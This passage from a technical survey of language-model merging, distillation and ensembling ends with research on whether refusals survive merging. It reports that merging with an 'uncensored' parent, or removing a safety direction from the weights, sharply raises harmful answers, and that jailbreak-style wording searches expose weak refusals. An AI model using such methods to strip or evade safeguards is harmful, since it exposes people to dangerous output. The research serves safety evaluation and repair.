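| Joint reinforcement learning | 61.2 |
| Distillation from the specialists | 61.6 |

Joint training took 10,051 GPU-hours, while training the specialists took 15,779 and distilling them took another 1,452. When joint training ran for the same total number of steps as the specialists, it finished about four points ahead. A developer who has no specialists yet and can run every environment together therefore has little reason to train specialists just to merge them.

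In this experiment, training on one skill usually improved the others, which explains how a merge could beat the specialists. The instruction-following specialist scored 67.8 on a mathematics competition, compared with 56.0 for the starting model, although its reinforcement learning had included no mathematics. Training on any of the other four skills barely improved tool use, yet the TIES merge of all five specialists scored 61.7 on the tool test, compared with 59.1 for the tool specialist.

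Joint training did much worse for robots. *Train Together or Merge Later?* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained GR00T N1.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, on 18 simulated kitchen tasks. Separate reinforcement learning raised the specialists' average success rate from 65.6% to 76.2%. With about the same total number of steps, joint reinforcement learning raised a single policy's rate only from 58.1% to 60.7%. The team suggests that competing tasks can hold back a jointly trained policy.

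Keeping the "action interface" fixed in every robot specialist during training raised the average success rate of four merging methods from 17.0% to 52.8%, before any reinforcement learning. The interface consists of the parts of a policy that translate between physical movements and the numbers inside the network. If specialists adjust their interfaces separately, averaging can ruin them even when they behave identically. Suppose a policy multiplies its input by an inner weight and then by an output weight. Specialist A has the weights 4 and 1, and specialist B has 1 and 4, so both multiply the input by 4. Their average has the weights 2.5 and 2.5, so it multiplies the input by 6.25.

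After reinforcement learning, five methods that produce one fixed merge scored between 52.3% and 62.8%. The best was only two points ahead of joint training, a gap that chance could produce over 900 test episodes. The team's own method, PolicyWeave, reached 74.1%. It keeps all 18 specialists' adapters. Before each episode, it measures how strongly each adapter responds to the first camera image and the instruction, then merges only the most relevant ones. If one adapter clearly responds most strongly, PolicyWeave uses it alone. Much of its success may therefore come from choosing the right specialist rather than from combining several.

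### Distilling specialists into one student

Developers who already have specialists can distil them into one model instead of merging them. Ma and colleagues compared on-policy distillation, in which the student model learns from its own attempts, with alternative methods. They used a model with 30 billion weights and specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering.

Distillation recovered 93.7% of the specialists' gains, joint training 88.2%, task arithmetic 85.7%, and training on one skill after another 77.5%. Plain averaging recovered only 32.8%, so the choice of merging method mattered more than whether to use a good merge or joint training. Xiaomi then used distillation for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights. The student beat the specialist teachers on five of seven tests, and its largest shortfall was 2.2 points.

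A later comparison is more favorable to merging. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, tuned each method separately on four models. One group of specialists had mixed skills (mathematics, following instructions and querying databases), and the other had three agents for long tasks (simulated housework, online shopping and database queries). The table shows the percentage of the specialists' gains that each method recovered. "Fine-tuning" means training the student on recordings of the specialists' successful attempts.

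| Model size (billions of weights) | Specialists | Weight merging | Joint training | Fine-tuning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Mixed skills | 86.2 | 92.3 | 94.7 | 96.9 |
| 1.7 | Three agents | 88.3 | 101.9 | 98.3 | 96.8 |
| 3 | Mixed skills | 99.7 | 93.2 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| 3 | Three agents | 77.6 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 97.9 |
| 4 | Mixed skills | 101.8 | 103.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
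| 4 | Three agents | 86.8 | 102.6 | 96.4 | 95.9 |
| 8 | Mixed skills | 98.9 | 102.3 | 98.2 | 97.9 |
| 8 | Three agents | 99.0 | 100.3 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

In models with 8 billion weights, merging did as well as distillation. In smaller models it was less reliable, especially for the three agents, whose skills overlapped more. Merging still required some GPU time because the team tested candidates from eleven merging methods. Joint training often recovered the most, but changing the training recipe for one skill may mean retuning the whole joint run. With merging, a developer can replace one specialist and merge again.

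On-policy distillation had no consistent advantage over fine-tuning, and for the largest model it used 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours for training. Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons that had favoured distillation. In the one most like their own experiment, the published scores were 31.2 for distillation and 25.7 for fine-tuning. With tuned settings and only the specialists' successful attempts as training data, the scores were 32.6 and 32.1. Weaker tuning could also explain part of the gap between the two methods in Ma and colleagues' results, which weren't among the four.

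Unlike weight merging, distillation can also combine specialists that are larger than the student. When Xie and colleagues used agents with 8 billion weights to teach their smallest model, fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the agents' gains, but the student's scores on other skills fell by an average of 14.8 points. On-policy distillation recovered only 73.3% of the gains, but the scores on other skills fell by 3.3 points.

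The specialists' training may help explain why merging recovered nearly everything here but less than half in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, where the specialists' weights had changed a lot. Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did, so specialists trained only with reinforcement learning tend to have more similar weights.

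Large laboratories often choose distillation. Xie and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 used on-policy distillation, while those of MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash fine-tuned their models on specialists' recorded attempts. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that developers like distillation because they can adjust each teacher's influence during training.

Developers can also merge first and distil afterwards. *No Pain, More Gain* (Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when on-policy distillation began from the specialists' common starting model, the student had difficulty learning from tool-use and medical teachers made by supervised fine-tuning, but learned successfully from a finance teacher made by reinforcement learning. Starting from a merge of the teachers improved the results, because the student's own attempts were then closer at the start to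 what the teachers would do. The city government of Rio de Janeiro built Rio 3.5 Open, a model with 397 billion weights, by merging two existing models and then distilling a stronger teacher into the result, according to the model's documentation, which Wang and colleagues cite.

Models can also be merged before reinforcement learning. In *Balanced Actor Initialization* (2025), ByteDance researchers describe a model that had learned long chains of reasoning from a stronger model, but whose answers became much shorter soon after reinforcement learning began. They averaged it with an instruction-following model, then averaged the result with the original pre-trained model before starting reinforcement learning. The answers no longer shortened sharply, and the final model scored an average of 55.2 over nine tests, compared with 51.5 without the merge.

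## How does an ensemble differ from a merged model?

An ensemble combines the parents' outputs, so their weights don't have to match. For the two ReLU networks whose averaged weights gave 0 for every input, averaging the outputs still gives |x|.

### Ways of pooling outputs

The simplest rule averages the probabilities that the models give to each option y:

p(y) = λ₁p₁(y) + λ₂p₂(y) + … + λₙpₙ(y)

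Another rule multiplies them, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

p(y) ∝ p₁(y)^λ₁ × p₂(y)^λ₂ × … × pₙ(y)^λₙ

With equal shares, this is the geometric mean. It gives the same result as averaging the models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The two rules can favour different options, as the travel agents show:

| | Bus | Train | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|
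| Agent that prefers cheap trips | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Agent that prefers fast trips | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean | 0.235 | 0.53 | 0.235 |

Averaging two agents' probabilities keeps options that either agent strongly favours, while multiplying them favours options that neither agent considers very unlikely. This difference matters when the agents have different goals. For predicting text, Lotfi and colleagues found that averaging probabilities consistently worked better than averaging logits.

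Other rules combine finished answers. A majority vote picks the most common answer, which suits questions with short answers, such as a number or a yes or no. For longer answers, one model can read the others' answers and either choose the best or write a new one that draws on all of them.

Routing sends each input to the model that seems best suited to it, so only one model has to answer. Lotfi and colleagues use a broader version, which computes a different weighted average of the models' adapters for each input. They tested ten specialists on 256 language tasks without identifying the task for the system. Routing performed best, followed by ensembling and then merging. Even an ensemble that weighted the specialists equally did better than a single adapter trained on all 256 tasks.

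A mixture-of-experts network also contains a router, but it is a single network, not an ensemble. Some of its layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and the router picks a few of them for each token. Developers normally train the router, the experts and the rest of the network together. An expert is part of a layer, so it can't answer a question by itself, whereas every member of an ensemble can.

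### Why ensembles help, and what limits them

Suppose N models estimate the same quantity. Each model's error has a mean of zero and a variance of s², and any two models' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is then

(1/N²) × [N × s² + N(N − 1) × rs²] = s² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

The first term in the square brackets comes from each model's own error, and the second from the N(N − 1) pairings of one model with another. As N grows, the variance falls towards rs² but never below it.

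If s² = 100, a single model's typical error is 10. Ten models with independent errors bring the variance down to 10. With r = 0.6, ten models only bring it down to 64, and a million models to 60, which is still a typical error of 7.7. Put differently, N correlated models are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.6, ten models are worth about 1.6. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same formula for the share of correct votes, with s² equal to p(1 − p) for models that are each right with probability p. Averaging also does nothing about a bias that all the models share.

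*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested the formula on questions that call for a rough estimate. It collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion weights and measured errors in powers of ten. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions, so thirty such answers were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, so thirty were equivalent to about 1.65.

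Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its typical error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74 to 79% if the answers had independent errors and no bias on any question. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of the error that a model's answers shared. Three rounds of debate made the answers within a team 93% less spread out but hardly changed the shared error.

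Three other papers measured correlations on different tasks. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject items such as computer programs and factual claims. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared repeated answers from one strong model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

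| Source | Task | Same model, asked again | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Rough estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Li and Hai | Approving or rejecting | 1.00 (median) | About 0.6 |
| Chen | Questions with checkable answers | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | – | 0.77 |

The papers calculate correlation in different ways, so comparisons within a row are safer than those between rows. The forecasting paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for correlations between human forecasters.

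Li and Hai also work out what correlation does to a majority vote. They assume that each model forms a hidden score and approves an item if the score passes a cutoff, and that these scores have a correlation of ρ. If each model is right with probability p, the error rate of an infinitely large committee is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. If p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, a single model is wrong 20% of the time and the infinite committee about 14% of the time.

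More accurate models can make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

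Correlations between pairs of models also don't show how often every model fails at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and no two models' errors are correlated. If the number of wrong models on each question is always zero or two, the three never all fail, but if it is always one or three, they all fail on a quarter of the questions.

Chen measured this joint failure on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of them, about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. A vote or a router can only return an answer that some member gave, so neither could have scored above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

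### Mixing different models or asking the best one again

Mixing different models often fails to beat asking one model repeatedly. Different models have less correlated errors, which should help, but mixing also brings in weaker models. Chen tried majority voting with all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models. On average, a trio scored 10 points below its best member on a hard test and 2 points below on easier ones. When the models were about equally accurate, however, mixing three of them beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

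Voting among many models has similar problems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, leaving out weak models gave a small gain. The best model and a vote among the top three both scored 90.0%, while votes among the top five or seven scored 91.1%. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams mixing five similar models had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models, but none of their 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made only of the best model.

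A weaker model can improve a vote if it is strong where the best model is weak. Suppose a test has two yes-or-no questions. Model A answers them correctly 90% and 40% of the time, and model B 20% and 80%, so A is better on average (65% to 50%). If each model answers many times and the majority decides, A alone gets only the first question right, and B only the second. An equal mix of their answers is right 55% of the time on the first question and 60% on the second, so the majority gets both right. *Best-of-∞* (2025) shows that this benefit depends on voting. If the system gives only one answer from a randomly picked model, no mix can do better on average than the best model alone.

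Systems in which one model combines the others' answers also depend heavily on the quality of those answers. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave one model six answers to combine and had another model judge the results against reference answers. The combined answers won 59.1% of comparisons when the six came from six different models, and 65.7% when all six came from the best of them, which won 53.1% alone. To favour mixing, the team also made a test that combined three subjects, each with a different best model. Only two mixtures beat combining several answers from a single model on that test, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. When the team tested the subjects separately, combining six answers from the best model for each subject beat all 13 mixtures.

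*Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) measures how much a model gains from reading good answers and how much from reading answers that differ from each other. Without help, the model answered 46.5% of 200 research questions correctly. Reading three answers from weaker models lowered its score to 41.5%, while reading three from stronger models raised it to 62.0%. One strong answer raised the score to 55.3%, and repeating that answer three times raised it to 58.7%. Most of the improvement came from having a good answer to read, and only about three points clearly came from having different answers.

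Routing could avoid the weaker models, but the router has to predict which model will be right. On an easier mix of tests, Chen calculates that a perfect router would beat the best single model by 4.4 points. A trained router scored 90.6% on new questions, against 90.1% for the best model, and more elaborate routers did no better. One of them, a language model given each question and a description of every model's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

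### When averaging weights matches averaging outputs

A merged model can sometimes behave almost exactly like an ensemble. Let θ̄ be the average of the parents' weights and dᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄ be the difference between parent i and the average. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives each parent's output:

f(θᵢ) = f(θ̄) + ∇f · dᵢ + ½ dᵢᵀHdᵢ + …

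Here ∇f contains the slopes of the output with respect to the weights, and H contains its curvatures. The differences dᵢ add up to zero, so the slope terms cancel when the parents' outputs are averaged:

average of f(θᵢ) = f(θ̄) + (1/2N) × Σ dᵢᵀHdᵢ + …

The left side is the ensemble and f(θ̄) is the merged model. The gap between them therefore shrinks with the square of the distance between the parents, while the parents' outputs differ in proportion to that distance.

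Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by the same weight w twice, so it outputs w² for an input of 1. If the parents have weights of 1.9 and 2.1, they output 3.61 and 4.41. The ensemble averages those outputs to get 4.01, while the merged model averages the weights to get 2 and outputs 4. If the parents' weights are 1 and 3, the ensemble outputs 5 and the merged model again outputs 4. The weights are now ten times as far apart, which makes the gap between the ensemble and the merged model a hundred times as large.

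*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves the general result for any number of parents, and *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) shows that the gap disappears if the output changes linearly with the weights between the parents. In practice, the approximation is close but not exact. Izmailov and colleagues compared networks saved at successive points in one training run. The predicted probabilities of the merged network and the ensemble differed by 0.079, compared with an average of 0.126 between successive networks.

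Wortsman and colleagues went further and estimated which of the two would have the lower loss. For two models with shares of 1 − α and α, and an ensemble that averages logits,

loss of merge − loss of ensemble ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) × (V − C)

C is the curvature of the merged model's loss along the line between the parents. If the loss forms a bowl there, C is positive, which favours merging. V measures how much the parents disagree about the answers to which the merged model gives appreciable probability. It is never negative, so it can only favour the ensemble, but it is small when the parents are similar or the merged model is confident. The formula predicted the measured differences well, except for models fine-tuned with the highest learning rate. These models had moved far from the base model, and ensembling them worked better than merging them.

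Wortsman and colleagues also found that ensembling made probabilities better calibrated but merging did not. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. A merged model can therefore be as accurate as an ensemble but have less reliable probabilities.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) shows that the same expansion applies to parents trained for different aims if their weights stay close. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with value models. While a language model writes, a value model scores each possible next token by the reward the finished text is likely to receive. The method then multiplies the language model's probability for each token by e^(γV), where V is the token's score and γ sets how strongly the score counts.

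The team trained separate value models for aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, all from Llama-2-7B. To combine two aims in various proportions, they either averaged the two value models' weights or ran both models and averaged their scores. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the two methods produced texts with almost identical rewards. Averaging scores was slightly better for helpfulness and humour with one type of value model, while averaging weights was better for two measures of summary quality with another type. Increasing an aim's share raised its reward at least as reliably with averaged weights as with averaged scores. Because the value models shared a base model, the experiment is good evidence about parent models that are close together but not about distant ones.

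The match is weaker for parents with very different tasks, and Lotfi and colleagues suggest that this is why their ensembles beat their merges. An ensemble can also show what a poor merge has lost, and *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) uses one this way. If the ensemble performs a task well and the merge doesn't, the parents had the necessary knowledge and averaging their weights lost it.

### An ensemble that acts over many steps

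An agent's early choices affect what its later ones can achieve, so an ensemble that does well on single questions may still be a poor agent. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling a token from the models' averaged probabilities is equivalent to picking one model at random, in proportion to its weight in the average, and sampling the token from that model. Either way, the probability of token y is λ₁p₁(y) + … + λₙpₙ(y), where λᵢ is model i's weight and pᵢ(y) is the probability it gives y. Picking a model at random means running only one model per token, which made generation 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast. The equivalence also means that an ordinary ensemble behaves as if it switched between models at random from token to token.

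Suppose a task has two steps, with a choice between A and B at each. The plan AA achieves the first agent's goal, BB achieves the second's, and AB and BA achieve neither. The first agent always plays A and the second always plays B. If a separate coin toss at each step picks which agent acts, the four plans are equally likely and half of all runs achieve neither goal. If a single toss picks one agent for the whole run, half the runs are AA and half are BB, so every run achieves one agent's goal. In both cases A and B are equally likely at each step, so looking at one step at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

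Longer plans make the problem worse. If a plan works only when all ten steps match, tossing a coin at every step produces a useful plan in 1 run out of 512.

Agents that can see what has already happened may repair some of this. After the first agent has played A, BB is no longer possible, so the second agent loses nothing by playing A as well. If each agent continues the other's plan with probability c, the share of useful runs is

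½ + c/2

With c = 0.8, 90% of the runs are useful. A language model reads all the preceding text, including what other models wrote, and is trained to produce plausible continuations, so it may well continue a plan that another model began. But seeing the history is not enough if an agent doesn't adapt to it. When steps can be reversed, an agent may also spend its turns undoing another agent's work.

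The ensemble itself can also use the history to adjust each agent's share. After each step, it can multiply each agent's original share by the probability that the agent would have taken all the actions so far, then rescale the shares to add up to 1. In the example, the second agent would never have played A, so its share falls to zero once A is played, and the first agent chooses all the remaining actions.

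This also works for less predictable agents. Suppose the first agent plays A 90% of the time at each step and the second plays it 10% of the time. After an A, their shares become 0.9 and 0.1, so the next step is A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Two steps also match 82% of the time if one agent is picked for the whole run, but only 50% of the time with a fresh toss at each step. Updating the shares always reproduces the single toss exactly, but every agent has to evaluate the whole history.

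Choosing an agent with a single toss limits each run to that agent's skills. If the first half of a task needs a programmer and the second half needs a negotiator, switching between agents is useful, as long as they all work on the same plan.

Shared memory can help them do so. The models in Fu and colleagues' ensemble share the written text but not their internal calculations. At the start of its turn, each model processes what the others have written since its last turn, so it can follow a plan that another model has written down but not one that is only represented internally. A note such as "we are following plan AA" makes the plan explicit and keeps it available if the harness deletes early steps to save space. However, the note doesn't work if any agent fails to follow it, such as one that always plays B.

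Merging the agents into one network doesn't guarantee consistency either. If the merged model gives A and B equal probability at every step, regardless of what it did before, it also wastes half its runs. Its consistency depends on whether it bases later choices on earlier ones.

Distillation can turn an ensemble into one model, and the training data determine which kind of ensemble the student imitates. If the student trains on complete runs, each produced by one agent, half the runs are AA and half are BB. A student that learns this pattern picks the first letter at random and then repeats it, like an ensemble that tosses a coin once per run to choose an agent. If the student instead learns to match the agents' averaged probabilities at each step, its target after an A is still 50% A and 50% B, so half its runs mix the two letters and fail.

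Lotfi and colleagues distilled their ensemble into a student model by training it on averaged next-token probabilities. The student did slightly better than equal-share averaging, but they tested it on predicting answers to separate tasks, not on carrying out long plans.

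## Which habits, flaws and safeguards does a merged model inherit?

The weights that fine-tuning changes to make a model better at coding also determine its tone, the name it gives itself and whether it refuses dangerous requests, so merging models mixes these traits along with their skills.

### Personality traits

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) applied task arithmetic to the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, on 10,000 dialogues each time, to make it high or low in one of the five traits. They call the ten resulting task vectors "personality vectors". To measure the effects, they interviewed each model with a standard 44-item questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

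| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to be high | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Original | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Fine-tuned to be low | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| Original minus the "high" vector | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Original minus the "low" vector | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

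The team multiplied each trait's vector by factors from 0.1 to 2 before adding it, and the correlation between the factor and the trait's score was above 0.9. Agreeableness scores could range from 1.1 to 4.9. With the full low-agreeableness vector, the model wrote that it cared only about people who could help it reach its goal. With twice the vector, it called the reader a pawn to use and then discard. The model's ability to follow instructions stayed about the same.

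Setting all five traits at once worked less well. The team merged a high or low vector for every trait, in all 32 combinations and at four strengths. The correlation between the intended and measured traits averaged about 0.58, or 0.65 when they first thinned out the vectors with DARE. Unlike vectors for unrelated tasks, these overlapped considerably (their cosine similarities were above 0.3, where 0 means no overlap), probably because all ten models had learned the same conversational style. Describing the desired personality in the prompt gave a correlation of 0.83 on the questionnaire. In a separate analysis of writing style, prompting and the best merging method were about equal, at 0.29 and 0.30.

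Subtraction mostly failed to produce opposite traits. In Sun and colleagues' figures, subtracting a "low" vector left all five scores below the original model's, although their text says it raised the trait. Subtracting the "high" vector lowered the scores further, so the vectors contain some information about direction. The altered models also tended to answer that an AI has no feelings. As with the toxicity vector in Llama-2-7B, subtraction removed something the vectors shared, in this case part of the ability to hold a natural conversation.

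The vectors also worked on other models made from the same Llama base. Adding the high-extraversion vector to a model trained to play Beethoven raised its extraversion from 2.4 to 3.9. The character admitted to being shy before the merge, but afterwards denied it and declared itself a genius. The same vector raised the extraversion of a Korean model from 3.15 to 4.44 and of a Chinese one from 2.25 to 3.75, although it was derived entirely from English dialogues. The low-extraversion vector hardly changed either model. Merging in a parent for its knowledge of a subject may therefore also bring in some of its manner, even in another language.

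### A model that used its parent's name

In June 2026 IplanRio, the computing company of the city of Rio de Janeiro, released its Rio 3.5 Open model. According to AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), the model's documentation originally described it as a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 that IplanRio itself had trained further. On 14 June a user called 00INDEX posted a complaint on the page of a rival model, Nex-N2-Pro, claiming that Rio's weights were a direct merge of about 60% Nex and 40% Qwen.

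The evidence came from comparing the weights. If Rio is a merge in which Nex has the share α, then for every weight

Rio − Qwen = α × (Nex − Qwen)

For example, a weight of 1 in Qwen and 3 in Nex should be about 2.14 in Rio if α is 0.57. Nex's developers estimated α separately for several types of layer and got values between 0.571 and 0.586. The two sets of differences also pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.984 to 0.993. Independent training would be very unlikely to produce such a match.

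They also asked the model 120 questions about its identity. Rio's online service used a built-in instruction that began "You are Rio". Without that instruction, the model called itself Nex in 95 of 120 answers and never called itself Rio. A model can pick up another model's name from its training data, so without the comparison of weights, these answers would be weak evidence of a merge.

AkitaOnRails did not reproduce the analysis, and Nex's developers had an interest in the result. IplanRio did confirm the merge, but not the exact proportions. In the corrected documentation, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, Prefeitura do Rio names both parents, apologises, and says staff uploaded the merged model by mistake instead of a final version that had also gone through distillation. In *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*, Gonçalves (2026) quotes IplanRio giving the same account and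 defending merging as a cheap way to get good results. Both parents' licences allowed such use, so the dispute was mainly about credit.

According to the documentation for Nex-AGI's *Nex-N2-Pro*, one parent, Nex, is a fine-tuned version of the other, Qwen. The merge was therefore Qwen plus a little under 60% of Nex's task vector, much like a personality vector added at reduced strength. The merged model still gave Nex's name about four times out of five.

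### Do refusals survive merging?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. In *Model merging and safety alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues showed that popular merging methods pass on a parent's bad behaviour as well as its expertise, so one poorly aligned parent can make the merged model poorly aligned too. To address this, they generated examples of safe answers and of the parents' special subjects, and used both to choose the merging settings.

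Later experiments separate the effect of the base model from that of the added parent. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged each of three chat models with a mathematics adapter and, separately, with an "uncensored" version of the same model, whose refusals had been removed. They used four merging methods at five strengths, which produced 120 merges. They gave every merge the same 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers agreed. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

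| Base model | Before merging | With the mathematics adapter | With the uncensored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | Always below 20, lowest 9 | Up to 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | Always below 17, lowest 7 | Up to 54 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | Roughly 51 to 65 | Roughly 51 to 65 |

The choice of merging method hardly mattered, as results from the four methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points. The two models with strong refusals kept them when merged with a harmless parent. Mistral, which refused less to begin with, got worse with either parent. Most of the apparent improvement from adding mathematics was a measurement error caused by how the classifiers judged requests for copyrighted text.

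An ordinary skills test wouldn't reveal the loss of refusals. Removing a single safety-related direction from Qwen's weights raised its share of harmful answers from 20% to 64%, but lowered its mathematics score only from 80% to 79% and its general knowledge score from 74% to 73%.

Testing with a fixed set of requests can also make a merged model look safer than it is. In such tests, the mathematics merges looked about equally safe on Qwen and Llama. When the team searched for wordings that would get past the refusals, the Qwen merges gave harmful answers much more often than the Llama merges. The weakness came mostly from the base model. Before any merging, the same search had raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers on a smaller set of requests from 24% to 48%, but Llama's only from 20% to 22%.

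A merge of two ordinary chat models usually seems to refuse harmful requests about as reliably as its parents. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of unmodified models from three families as a baseline for other experiments, and gave them 520 harmful requests. The Llama 2 merge gave harmful answers to 1.9% of requests, compared with 3.1% and 8.1% for its parents. The Llama 3 merge did so for 3.1%, compared with 1.0% and 1.9% for its parents, and the Mistral merge for 24.0%, compared with 25.0% and 21.9%. But the team also found that a merged model can fail safety tests that both of its parents pass, so the merged model needs to be tested as well.

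A merged model can keep refusing harmful requests while losing other safe behaviors. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, one to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse disguised harmful requests. They then merged the two in equal shares. SLERP, one of the methods in the table, follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line, and DARE-TIES applies DARE before TIES.

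| Model | Harm graded correctly (%) | Disguised harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept nearly all of the refusal specialist's resistance and much of its tendency to refuse harmless requests, but almost none of the grading skill. Guessing among four grades would be right about a quarter of the time. The models scored far below that, probably because they often failed to give a usable grade, so they may understand harm better than their scores indicate.

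The two task vectors were almost exactly at right angles, so overall the parents' changes to the weights did not oppose each other. The refusal specialist had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading specialist on about 9,000, and the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer. TIES favors larger changes, so where the parents disagreed about the sign of a change, it kept the refusal specialist's sign 73.5% of the time.

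To check this explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples and merged again. The DARE-TIES merge now graded 20.0% of requests correctly but refused only 29.2% of the harmful ones. The merges made with the other three methods still graded 10.5% or less correctly. The size of the changes therefore matters, but it can't fully explain the result. The team tested only one small model and gave the specialists equal shares in every merge. Giving the grading specialist a larger share might have worked better.

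### Merging as a repair

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which the share of harmful answers rose from under 5% to over 40% after such training. *SafeTune* (2026) describes one explanation, that refusals depend on a small set of directions in the weights and training on a broad task overwrites them. If the change is that limited, mixing some of the original weights back in might restore the refusals.

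The simplest repair is to average the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which is the same as keeping only a fraction of the task vector. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that this averaging reduced the loss of safety across several models and tasks while improving performance on the new task. It needs no safety training data, which helps because developers rarely publish the data they originally used.

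Other methods try to restore the refusals without losing any of the new skill. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers with those of a safer model. *SafeCOMM* (2025) applied this method to models for the telecommunications industry, and made the safer model by fine-tuning an ordinary chat model on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. On one test, this fine-tuning cut the harmfulness score of Llama-3.1-8B from 11.3 to 3.8, and that of Qwen-2-7B from 18.2 to 7.5. Those scores are for the safer model before merging, not for the repaired model.

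*EnchTable* (2025) adds a "safety vector" to the fine-tuned model. A large safety vector could damage the skill learned in fine-tuning, so the method first scales down the whole vector, then adjusts how much of it to add in each layer based on how strongly it interferes with the task vector there.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a related method that doesn't merge models. It takes the direction of internal activity associated with refusal in the original model and writes it into the weights of the fine-tuned one. This made several fine-tuned models substantially safer while preserving their specialized abilities. The original model's refusal direction still works in the fine-tuned models, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves the underlying structure in place. That would explain why merging with the original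 can restore refusals.

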